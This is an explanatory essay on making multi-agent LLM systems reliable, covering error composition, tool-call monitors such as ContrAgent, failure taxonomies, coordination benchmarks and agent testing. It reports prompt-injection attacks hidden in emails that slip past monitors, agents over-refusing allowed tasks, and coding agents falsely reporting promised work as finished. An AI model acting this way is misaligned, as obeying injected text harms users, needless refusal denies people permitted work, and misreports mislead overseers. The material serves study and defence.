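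To be 99% confident that a step succeeds at least 98% of the time, a developer needs to run 228 random test cases without a failure. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines such results by adding the failure probabilities and multiplying the confidence levels. If five steps are each tested this way, the developer can be about 95% confident that all five succeed together at least 90% of the time.

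They also used their tool to show the benefit of verifying parts separately. In a simulated emergency-braking system, they assumed that two distance sensors met their manufacturers' specifications and proved that the system then measured distance accurately. The proof covered 35% of the driving conditions, so they could spend all their simulation time on the rest. After eight hours, they could guarantee a safe distance in 94.59% of cases, compared with 91.55% when they tested the whole system as one unit. Developers of a refund system could similarly use proofs for the code that compares amounts and reserve most of their tests for the policy agent's judgement.

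### Why independence is doubtful

Assuming that steps fail independently makes little difference for a chain in which every step must succeed (here, 90.4% instead of 90%). The assumption is much more dangerous when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If the policy agent is wrong in 2% of cases and a reviewer independently misses 2% of those errors, a wrong decision gets through in 0.04% of all cases. If the reviewer uses the same model and misreads the same receipts, the figure could be as high as 2%, which is 50 times as high.

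Shared errors appear to be common. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model judged the same teammate in the card game Hanabi. With Claude models, all three copies were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. With GPT-5.4-mini, they were wrong together 3.5 times as often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more on their errors when they share a developer or base architecture, and when they are more accurate.

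Using models from different companies helps only partly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gave 480 questions to 15 leading models, and all 15 were wrong on 16 of them (3.3%). A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs of language models predicted that all 15 would be wrong on only 0.11%. The gap remained when only one model from each provider was included.

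Ordinary tools have the same problem. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) describes a redaction tool that misses private data with probability *p*. Running it twice on the same file reduces the risk to *p*² only if the two runs fail independently. If the second run misses whatever the first one missed, the risk is still *p*. The paper's method computes the highest risk that any correlation could produce. In one example, an agent redacts a file, merges it with another and sends the result to an outside company. The chance of a leak is 27.2% assuming independence but 30% in the worst case, which triggers a rule that blocks transfers at 30%.

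A measured rate also holds only for inputs like those in the test. Vin and colleagues' guarantees apply to the simulated driving conditions they sampled. Similarly, an agent that handled 98% of ordinary complaints correctly may do much worse on complaints fraudsters wrote to deceive it. Replacing one agent can also change the inputs of the next. If a new policy agent words its approvals differently, the payment agent's old success rate no longer applies, even though the payment agent is unchanged.

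### Monitors that check tool calls

Rules about the order of actions are easier to enforce than rules about judgement. ContrAgent, the system that Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) describe in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call before it runs. It works with simple tests that a program can answer with yes or no, for example whether the agent is calling the refund tool or whether the amount is at most 42 dollars. Temporal logic combines these tests into rules about sequences:

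(no *pay* until *approve*) or (never *pay*)

ContrAgent turns such a rule into a small state machine. This one starts in a waiting state, and an approval moves it to a state where payment is allowed. A payment call in the waiting state would violate the rule, so the monitor rejects the call and sends the agent a message to get approval first. A rule that every payment must lead to a confirmation email can't be definitively violated during a run, because the agent can still send the email. The monitor therefore sends the agent a reminder at the end of the run and records a failure if no email follows. ContrAgent can also count calls and tokens, so a contract may include resource limits.

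The main experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash on 280 tasks in seven areas, including banking, healthcare and an online market. The written procedures allowed some tasks and forbade others.

| Safeguard | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
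| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

Putting the rules in the prompt made the agent refuse many allowed tasks, and the second model was even stricter. With the weaker Flash-Lite model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Checks outside the model are useful in practice because replacing the model doesn't weaken them.

The contracts were less complete than these figures suggest. On 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, they detected only 75% of the violations, and Xiao and colleagues attribute nearly all the misses to rules that the contracts didn't cover. They also replayed recorded attacks that hid instructions in emails or search results. Blocking calls that broke the contracts would have cut successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. Of the attacks that got past the monitor, 82% involved no harmful tool call, for example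 because they changed only what the agent told the user.

Contracts can also be used to grade finished runs, but a count of violations means little until someone has decided which rules matter. In three customer-service domains, Claude 3.7 reached the right final result in all four attempts on 25–60% of tasks, but there was no task where all four attempts also followed every rule. Almost all of these runs had broken a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. When that rule is left out, all four attempts were correct and free of violations on 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains.

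ContrAgent supervises one agent at a time and treats the others as part of its environment. Xiao and colleagues leave composing contracts across agents to future work, so their experiments don't test the kind of argument that links the policy and payment agents.

### Are three layers required?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Their example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. A first layer can reject a plan that breaks the rules on rest periods before the robot observes anything. Only after observing its surroundings can a second layer discover that one room is closed for a clinical procedure. A third layer must act during the movement itself, when a resident steps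 into the corridor. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next one's assumption, and the probability that all three hold is

*p*(first) × *p*(second, given the first) × *p*(third, given both)

With their illustrative numbers, this is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or 85.7%.

A check can't use information that doesn't exist yet, but the proof that three layers are the minimum depends on conditions that suit a robot better than a refund system. For example, authorization must be complete before the agent observes the world, whereas the shop can't tell whether a refund is authorized until it has read the order record. A refund also has no continuous movement for the third layer to control. And under the proof's definitions, any single component that makes the three checks in sequence is a three-layer architecture with hidden boundaries. This makes the claim almost impossible to refute and of little use to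 a developer deciding how many separate components to build.

Some of the mathematics is also wrong. The paper presents one formula as a lower bound on safety, but it is an upper bound. In the paper's own example, it gives 83.0%, while the exact formula gives 82.6%. The 85.7% is also supposed to be exact, so the illustrative inputs are inconsistent with each other.

It is still good advice to place each check where the information it needs first becomes available, and to measure each layer on the cases that earlier layers let through. The architecture covers only single agents. For groups of agents, Bensalem and colleagues propose another layer that traces each instruction back to a person with authority, which is close to what Zheng and Yang built.

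### What contracts cannot state

The message-writing agent's contract can require the email to contain the amount paid and go to the address on the order, but it can't easily require the apology to be clear and courteous. A second model could grade the email, but its grade is uncertain, and turning uncertain grades into yes or no loses information. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe two messages that a classifier rates as 45% and 25% likely to contain confidential information. A simple monitor with a 50% threshold would allow both, although the chance that at least one is confidential may be as high as 70%.

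Contracts also have difficulty checking whether free text is true. If the records agent writes that the customer "has had no refunds before", a format check can't verify the claim. If the shop instead requires the number of refunds and a reference to the database entry, a program can compare the two. This works for claims that correspond to a record, but not for the policy agent's account of what the customer meant. Xiao and colleagues' contracts found 87% of the unsafe interactions in a set of 571 recorded interactions, and the ones they missed depended on meaning rather than procedure.

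Contracts cannot check facts that are missing from the interface. All five agents can meet their contracts, with a valid approval and the right amount, even if the customer lied and the kettle arrived in perfect condition. The shop would have to ask for the kettle back to find out.

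## How agents fail when they work together

The refund system may look up the same order twice, stop halfway or pay two refunds even when the customer is honest and each of the five agents can do its own job. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues failures like these, and much of the later research uses its categories.

### The MAST catalogue

Cemri and colleagues collected traces from seven open-source software frameworks for building groups of agents. The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of the tasks, which covered programming, mathematics and general assistance.

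Six experts read 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five of the frameworks. They started without a list of failures and noted what went wrong until they found nothing new in further traces. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three groups. The shares below come from the latest version of the paper and differ from those in earlier versions.

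| Group | Share of failures | Most common modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognizing when to stop (12.4%), not following the task (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.4% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), guessing instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or partial checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

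Three annotators labelled 15 traces independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled all 1,642 traces. Its kappa with the human experts was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures people had marked, and people agreed with 83% of its labels. The shares in the table therefore depend mainly on one model's judgement.

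They also count failures rather than failed tasks, and successful runs contain failures too. Some modes don't require several agents, since a lone agent can also ignore part of its task or act against its own reasoning. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that repeated steps, lost history and conversation resets, as MAST defines them, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. These teams have other problems, such as not discovering what another agent can do.

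### What the repairs achieved

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the systems. In the first, a pair of agents worked on 200 mathematics problems. A clearer prompt with a section on verification raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75% with GPT-4 and from 84.25% to 89% with GPT-4o. Splitting the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier achieved nearly the same gain with GPT-4o but no significant gain with GPT-4.

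The second system, ChatDev, simulates a software company. Its product officer sometimes ended discussions before the chief executive had agreed. Stricter roles raised success on a set of programming tasks from 25% to 34.4%. Sending work back until the technology officer confirmed that it satisfied all reviews raised success to 40.6%. There were only 32 tasks, so these gains were three and five more finished programs. On an easier benchmark, success rose from 89.6% to 90.3% with the first change and 91.5% with the second. Cemri and colleagues concluded that such repairs help but leave most of the problem unsolved.

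### Lost instructions and repeated work

In one MAST trace, a supervisor agent needs a phone agent to log in to a service. The phone agent knows the required username format but doesn't mention it. The supervisor sends a name in the wrong format and never asks why the login fails, so the two repeat the attempt until the task fails. Agents can also fail to follow instructions that all of them have. A user asked ChatDev for a word game that picks a random word each day without a fixed word list, but the agents wrote a program with a fixed list.

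Agents often repeat work because one lacks a fact that another already has. Suppose the records agent reports when the kettle arrived, and the policy agent later asks for the delivery date. The orchestrator could pass on the date, but instead it starts the records agent again to look up the same order. Without an orchestrator, agents can duplicate whole jobs. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) describes coding agents that pick the same task or redo a fix that another agent has already delivered. It proposes a shared set of task records that agents read and update as they work.

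### Endless questions and mutual waiting

Suppose the policy agent asks whether the kettle broke in transit. The orchestrator asks in return which kinds of damage the rules cover, and the policy agent answers that this depends on how the kettle broke. Each message is a sensible reply to the last, but only the customer knows how the kettle broke, and neither agent has asked them. Limiting the number of rounds would stop the exchange and its growing cost, but it wouldn't answer the question.

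Agents can also deadlock, stopping each other without exchanging any messages. If the payment agent waits for proof that the customer's email address works, and the message-writing agent waits for payment confirmation before sending anything, neither will ever act.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) measures deadlock with the dining philosophers problem. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five take their left fork at once, no right fork is free. The benchmark counts a deadlock whenever every fork is taken and no agent has two, even though an agent could still put one down. It also counts runs that reach the time limit as deadlocks.

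When the agents acted simultaneously without exchanging messages, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that moved at random deadlocked in only 13%. A likely reason is that copies of one model in the same position tend to make the same choice, while random agents rarely do. With 20 to 30 runs per model, GPT-5.2's result is statistically indistinguishable from random play.

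Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the rules for Gemini, the model that had done worst. One round of messages before each move barely helped, leaving the deadlock rate at 87%, but three rounds removed the deadlocks because the agents could adjust their plans to each other. Telling even-numbered agents to reach right first and odd-numbered agents to reach left first also brought the rate to 0%. That instruction adds one paragraph to the prompt, whereas three rounds of messages need four to five times as many model calls.

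### Conflicting edits to shared state

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example in which two coding agents start from the same price service. One adds a cache, which stores each price after the first lookup, and makes the existing update function clear the stored copy. The other, which can't see this change, adds a bulk update that writes straight to the database. Each change passes its own tests, and Git merges them without a conflict. In the merged code, if a lookup returns 100 and a bulk update then sets the price to 80, the next lookup still returns 100 because the bulk update doesn't clear the cache.

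GPT-5.5's changes failed after merging in 105 of 108 runs on tasks that Xia and colleagues constructed to have such dependencies. A short message describing the other agent's finished change prevented the failure in 82% of runs. But this kind of failure occurred in only one of 834 runs on pairs of real changes that human reviewers had already accepted into a project. Review had probably made those changes compatible, so neither set of runs shows how often the problem occurs in ordinary work before review.

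The refund system has a similar weakness. If the customer complains by email and again through a web form, two runs may both read that order 4417 has no earlier refund, and both may then pay 40 dollars. Databases prevent this by locking a record while someone uses it, or by checking before the final write whether the record has changed. *CoAgent* (2026) explains why neither method transfers easily to agents. An agent may hold a lock for minutes while the model works, which blocks every other agent that needs the record and makes deadlock routine. With the second method, an agent that finds a change must redo its work, which wastes all its earlier model calls. The shop can avoid most of this by having the payment service check for an earlier refund at the moment of payment, so that the lock lasts only a fraction of a second.

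### Accepted errors and weak final checks

The documentation for the MAST software gives a minimal example of one agent accepting another's error. The first agent needs the sum of 1 + 1, the second answers 3, and the first thanks it and declares the task complete. In a subtler case, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces a confident forecast to a chain of agents in which the later ones never checked whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

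Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 failed debates, mostly among small open models, and compared them with 500 successful ones. At least one error occurred in 91% of the successful debates, and reasoning errors were equally common in both sets (35%). But agents persisted with a wrong view of the problem in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones, and agreed too early in 71% and 20% respectively. Once agents had seen each other's answers, reasoning errors became rarer and problems with consensus more common.

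Letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. New evidence seems to help more than opinions from additional agents.

A final check should catch errors the agents have accepted, but many checks are superficial. ChatDev's reviewers approved a chess program after confirming, among other things, that the code compiled. They never tested it against the rules of chess, and it had bugs that made it unusable. Similarly, a refund checker that reads only the confirmation email would approve a refund even if the payment had failed.

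### How errors add up

Suppose five workers each make an error 10% of the time, independently, and any error spoils the result. The group then fails in 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, of runs. A checker that catches 75% of errors, has them corrected and never rejects good work would cut each worker's remaining error rate to 2.5% and the group's failure rate to 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%.

A single agent doing all five parts would have the same five chances to go wrong, so the 41% failure rate comes from the length of the job rather than from dividing it. This fits the modest error amplification that Kim and colleagues measured.

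The checker is much less useful if it shares the workers' blind spots. Suppose it can never detect 60% of their errors and catches 75% of the rest. It then catches only 30% of all errors, and the group fails in 30% of runs.

| Checking | Errors left per worker | Group fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 41% |
| One independent checker | 2.5% | 12% |
| Two independent checkers | 0.6% | 3% |
| One checker with the shared blind spot | 7% | 30% |
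| Two checkers with the shared blind spot | 6.25% | 28% |
| Any number of checkers with the shared blind spot | At least 6% | At least 27% |

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this ceiling by giving each error its own probability of passing a check. Errors that are almost certain to pass one check will pass most of the others too. The paper recommends measuring a checker on errors made by the workers it checks, because a checker that is excellent at catching artificial errors may still miss the workers' errors.

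The 60% in this example is illustrative, but real blind spots do overlap. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reported that the defects found by pairs of reviewers overlapped by 52% when both used the same model and by 37–46% when they used different ones, so a different model adds some new findings. However, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that, across 15 open models, pairing different model families lowered the correlation of their errors but did not shrink the blind spot.

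A checker with a fresh context can help even if it uses the same model as the workers. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often leave errors in their own output that they would correct if the errors came from someone else. But giving the workers a better model can make checking harder. According to *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), stronger models make subtler errors, which an unchanged checker misses more often. If the workers' error rate halves to 5% but the checker's catch rate falls from 75% to 50%, the group still fails in 12% of runs.

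### Coding agents that share a project

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same program. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message the other, and the merged code had to pass the tests for both features. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent adding both features. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

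Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent proceeded as if its partner's clearly announced work did not exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. For example, one agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and reported it finished, but the merged code didn't contain it. In the other 26%, the agents failed to communicate, such as when one didn't answer a direct question. Messages reduced conflicts over who edited which lines but did not significantly raise success, because agents could agree on the lines and still choose incompatible designs.

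The newer and stronger Claude Opus 4.8 has some of the same difficulties. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao et al., 2026) studied pairs of requests from two developers who don't know about each other. Some pairs called for conflicting changes to the same code, although one careful solution could satisfy both. Others needed the two agents to agree on an interface. The table shows how often the combined code met both requests.

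| Arrangement with Claude Opus 4.8 | Conflicting changes | Shared interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, aware but without messages | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, with the best message system | 32% | 77% |
| Two at once, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% |

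Six combinations of open models and agent software showed the same large drop when agents worked at the same time. Both benchmarks use tasks chosen to require coordination, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents interfere with each other in everyday projects.

The messages seem to have improved. Khatua and colleagues found many vague and repetitive messages, whereas Opus 4.8 agents discussed the right piece of code in 88% of their conversations about conflicting changes and reached a concrete agreement in 59%. But the agents left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before their first edit. Sometimes they agreed on a correct design and then each left the merging to the other.

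When both agents knew both requests, they usually decided who would own the disputed code. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. Agents that took turns overwrote each other's work more often when they could see the history of earlier edits (30% of hand-offs, compared with 15% without it), apparently because they mistook their partner's changes for failed attempts at their own task.

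### Better models or better design

The clearest evidence that design matters comes from experiments that keep the model fixed. In *DPBench*, adding one paragraph cut the same model's deadlock rate from 90% to zero. Mediratta and colleagues let Opus 4.8 debug its code against the tests used to grade it. One agent given both requests succeeded on 98% of the conflicting changes, while two agents, each with the tests for its own request, succeeded on 38%. The model could write the code, so the remaining failures came from how the work was divided and combined. Having agents take turns fixes much of this problem for two agents but would be impractical for hundreds.

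To compare models and designs together, we can use data from Cemri and colleagues, who ran an older, weaker model (CodeLlama 7B) and a stronger one (Qwen2.5-Coder 32B) in both ChatDev and a similar framework, MetaGPT. Each number is how many traces out of 100 contained that failure.

| Failure | ChatDev, weaker | ChatDev, stronger | MetaGPT, weaker | MetaGPT, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting off the task | 76 | 9 | 57 | 0 |
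| Losing conversation history | 46 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Repeating finished steps | 97 | 96 | 99 | 35 |
| Not recognizing when to stop | 97 | 94 | 76 | 3 |
| Missing or partial checks | 67 | 16 | 55 | 51 |

The stronger model nearly eliminated drift and lost history in both frameworks. It reduced repetition and failures to stop in MetaGPT but not in ChatDev, so reducing those problems took both a better model and a suitable design. Both frameworks include agents that check the work, but ChatDev emphasizes verification more, with separate phases for testing and review. With the stronger model, missing or partial checks became much rarer in ChatDev but stayed about as common in MetaGPT.

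Newer models have continued to improve at some kinds of coordination. *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning for groups of embodied agents such as robots, compares GPT-5.6-sol with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The larger model scored 96.5 to the smaller model's 10.9 on keeping two agents from using the same resource at once, and 94.2 to 12.9 on hand-offs. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) found a similar pattern across eleven models. The weakest lost about half their solo success when they had to coordinate, and the best lost less.

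A model that is better at everything else can still be worse at dividing up work. On task allocation in *CoCoBench*, GPT-5.6-sol scored 57.3 and GPT-5.4-mini 81.7, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.4. A team that upgrades its orchestrator should therefore retest how it assigns work.

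## How a single agent is tested on its own

Developers also test agents one at a time, because testing the whole refund system after every change would be slow and a failure might not show which of the five agents caused it. Software engineers call a test of a single component a unit test. It usually relies on mocks, which are stand-ins with preset behaviour that replace a model, a tool or another agent.

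### A unit test of the payment agent

The developer first sets the payment agent's entire input, which consists of its instructions and a message asking it to refund 40 dollars on order 4417 under approval 881. The orchestrator doesn't run, because the developer has already written its message. A mock replaces the payment service. It accepts the same calls and returns a confirmation number, but it only adds the payment to an initially empty list in memory. The agent then runs until it reports back.

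Next, the test software checks a few assertions, which are statements that must be true for the test to pass. The trace must contain exactly one payment call, with the right order, amount and approval. The list must contain one payment of 40 dollars, and the agent's report must include the mock's confirmation number. Changing the approval or the mock's behaviour creates more tests, some of which would be hard to set up with a real payment service.

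| Situation | Correct final state | Correct report |
|---|---|---|
| Valid approval, service accepts | One payment of 40 dollars | Confirmation number |
| Request for 400 dollars, approval for 40 | No payment | Refusal, with the reason |
| Service rejects the payment | No payment | Payment failed |
| Service pays, but its reply never arrives | One payment of 40 dollars | Confirmed, or status unknown |

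The last situation catches an agent that simply tries again and pays twice.

### Replacing the model or keeping it live

A mock can also replace the language model inside the payment agent. The developer writes the model's outputs in advance, such as a tool call for 40 dollars, and the test runs only the ordinary code around the model. The test should give the same result every time, and it uses no tokens. The developer can script a mistake that a real model rarely makes, such as a call for 400 dollars, and check that the runtime blocks it.

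Such a test can't measure how often the real model would ask for 400 dollars. To measure that, the developer runs the real model with a mock payment service, so mistakes cost only the tokens.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of test. Its software saves a trace of each exchange with the user, including the inputs and times of every call, and uses mocks to make the model behave in a chosen way. Assertions then search the trace, so a test can check that the agent called a particular tool, regardless of its reply.

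One of the two case studies is an assistant for drivers. In one test, a mocked model offers to diagnose the car, calls the tools that fetch the vehicle's status and the customer's record, and reports that everything is fine. The customer then asks for winter tyres, and the test switches to the live model. It passes if the agent looks up the available appointments and books one for the right reason. The scripted opening brings every run to the same point, so only the part under test varies. Because the assertions don't check wording, the developers can test another language by translating the customer's messages.

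The other agent helps engineers find the causes of cloud failures. Its developers mock the tools' outputs to imitate a known fault, such as a changed network rule, and check that the agent identifies it. Another test requires the agent to look up the system's architecture before it reads the error logs, because several services produce similar errors.

Kohl and colleagues, who work at BMW and Amazon Web Services, report that their developers found the causes of problems faster and could reuse tests. They didn't measure time saved or bugs caught, and they call for a larger study that does. Their tests of the driver assistant ran 135 of the 136 statements in its code, but a statement can run during a test and still be wrong.

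### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a live agent fails each run with probability *p*, independently of the other runs. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 100 clean runs, the bound is 2.95%, so the results are still compatible with almost 300 bad payments in 10,000 refunds. The bound is approximately 3/*n* for *n* clean runs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

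If some runs fail, the bound is the highest failure rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing so few failures. One failure in 100 runs, instead of none, raises the bound from 3.0% to 4.7%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses this method to limit the errors of model judges. The usual error bar, based on the normal distribution, is misleading here because it shrinks to zero as the success rate approaches 0% or 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out this problem, which would make 100 runs without a failure look like proof that the agent never fails.

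A hundred runs on the same complaint about a kettle are much weaker evidence than runs on a hundred different complaints, because repeated runs tend to have the same result. *LEAF* (2026), a test of models that control robots, repeated tasks that an agent had failed. Two new attempts at the same task had the same result 90% of the time with Claude Opus 5.5 and 72% of the time with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Test cases should therefore vary as much as real requests do.

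### Comparing two versions

Suppose the old payment agent passes 92 of 100 cases and a version with a new prompt passes 86. If these are the true success rates, running each version once would give the same result for both 80% of the time and favour the worse version 7% of the time. Even 100 runs of each are too few to show which version is better, because the 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points. The new version could be anywhere from 15 points worse to 3 points better. With 400 runs of each and the same success rates, the margin would be about 4 points, which is small enough to show that the new version is worse.

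Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes three verdicts for such tests: pass, fail and inconclusive. A new version fails if there is enough evidence that

*p*(new) < *p*(old) − *δ*

where *p* is the success rate and *δ* is the largest decline the developer will tolerate.

Running both versions on the same cases makes the comparison more precise. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can prove programs correct, uses McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that exactly one of two configurations solves. Suppose 8 refund cases pass only with the old agent and 2 pass only with the new one. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 11% of the time. This is a reason to run more cases, but it is not good evidence that the new agent is worse.

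Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point decline takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the decline. Fifty scenarios would need 5,000 runs, which at $5 to $15 each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The cost depends heavily on the agent, though. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 runs cost $227, or about 3 cents each.

The estimate of 100 runs assumes that the old success rate is already known to be 90%. If the developer has to measure both rates, a standard calculation gives more than 200 runs of each version. Sequential testing can reduce the number by checking the evidence after every run and stopping once it is strong enough. It cut runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments. The developer must choose the stopping rule in advance, because stopping whenever the results look good makes errors more likely.

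### Grading steps or outcomes

All these calculations need a pass or a fail for each run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains that the same request can have many acceptable answers, so comparing the agent's answer with a fixed text rarely works.

One way to test an agent is to grade its steps. In an example from Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, an agent gets a question about the weather in Mountain View and passes if it searches the web, regardless of its answer. For agents that change stored data over many turns, Anthropic had more success grading the final state than the steps, because agents can reach the right state in different ways. For long jobs, its engineers suggest checking the state at a few intermediate points instead of checking every step.

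A test should check an agent's steps as well as its outcome when a step is itself a requirement. The records agent may use any query that finds the right order, so a test that requires one particular query will reject good runs. But the payment agent must not pay before it has an approval, even if the approval arrives a minute later and the final state looks correct. Its test therefore needs to check both the outcome and that the approval came before the payment.

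### Model judges and human testers

Neither method can easily grade the text of an apology or a research report. For its research system, Anthropic used a language model as a judge, which checked whether:

- the claims matched the sources
- the citations supported the claims
- the report covered everything the user had asked for
- the sources were of good quality
- the agent had used suitable tools a reasonable number of times

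The engineers tried separate judges for different aspects, but a single call with one prompt gave the most consistent results and matched human judgments most closely. It returned scores from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail grade.

The engineers began with about 20 queries that resembled real use. At that stage, a change to a prompt could raise success from 30% to 80%, or from 6 queries to 16. A set this small is much less useful once an agent works well, because a drop from 90% to 80% is only two queries. Human testers found problems that the automated tests had missed. For example, early agents chose web pages written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs. The engineers then added advice to the prompts on choosing sources.

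Judges make mistakes, and a small rate of false alarms can distort the results when most outputs are good. Let *θ* be the true failure rate, TPR the share of bad outputs that the judge flags and FPR the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake. The share it flags in total is

*q* = *θ* × TPR + (1 − *θ*) × FPR

which gives

*θ* = (*q* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a judge flags 90% of bad refund emails and 5% of good ones. If it flags 8% of all emails, the true failure rate is 3.5%, and about 60% of the flagged emails are fine. This estimate is sensitive to the judge's error rates. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of good emails instead of 5%, the estimate rises to 5.7%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore combines many judged outputs with a small sample that people have labelled.

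### What developers test in practice

Developers mostly test the parts around the model. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) classified samples of tests from 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications. Tests targeted tools and similar resources in 30% of cases for frameworks and 39% for applications. Only about 5% of tests in either group targeted the model, and about 1% targeted prompts. Mocks and similar stand-ins appeared in 24% of framework tests and 21% of application tests.

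It makes sense to put most unit tests where results are repeatable. But unless developers also evaluate their prompts, as some may do outside these test files, a new prompt or a model update can make an agent worse while every test still passes.

Testing has large gaps even for an agent's ordinary code. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied ten widely used agents, focusing on the code that depends on the model's output. On average, the existing tests ran 44% of the lines in this code. When the researchers inserted small artificial faults into it, the tests detected 34% of them, with results for individual agents ranging from 4% to 71%.

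The researchers also sampled 700 decision points in this code. The tests tried every possible result for 38% of the decisions about tool actions, but for only 14% of the decisions about orchestrating agents. Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool calls are easier to test because they have a defined format, while orchestration depends on everything that happened earlier in the run. Their own test generator found 122 bugs in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown.

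Tests for attacks are even rarer. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered requirements such as security, performance and resilience. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* and found few tests with hostile inputs or failures spanning several tool calls. In 152 of the projects, agents had several ways to get similar capabilities, so a safeguard on one might not cover another. For example, if the payment agent could also reach the payment service by running a command, tests of its refund tool would miss that route.

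### What isolation hides

Mocks tend to behave more predictably than the partners they replace. Suppose the mock payment service takes amounts in dollars and the real one takes them in cents. An agent that sends "40" to pay a customer $40 will pass its unit test, but the real service will pay the customer 40 cents. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), a study of mocks written by language models, distinguishes between whether a test runs successfully and whether it can detect faulty interactions between a component and its dependencies. The shop could reduce this risk by regularly running the same checks on the mock and on a test version of the real service.

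Xiong and colleagues found that all ten agents had tests with many mocks, but the quality of the mocks varied. Kimi Code's tests caught 71% of the artificial faults, the highest share. Its reusable mocks produce model responses with all the required fields, reproduce valid sequences of messages and imitate network connections. OpenClaw's mocks are less systematic, and its tests caught 53% of the faults. Other differences between the two projects may also have contributed to this gap.

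Testing an agent in isolation also limits the inputs it receives. The unit test gives the payment agent a clear request with an order number, an amount and an approval, but in the full system the orchestrator might write "go ahead with the refund we discussed" to an agent that never saw the discussion. Developers can add such messages from real traces to the unit tests, but a new prompt or model for the orchestrator may produce messages that the tests don't cover.

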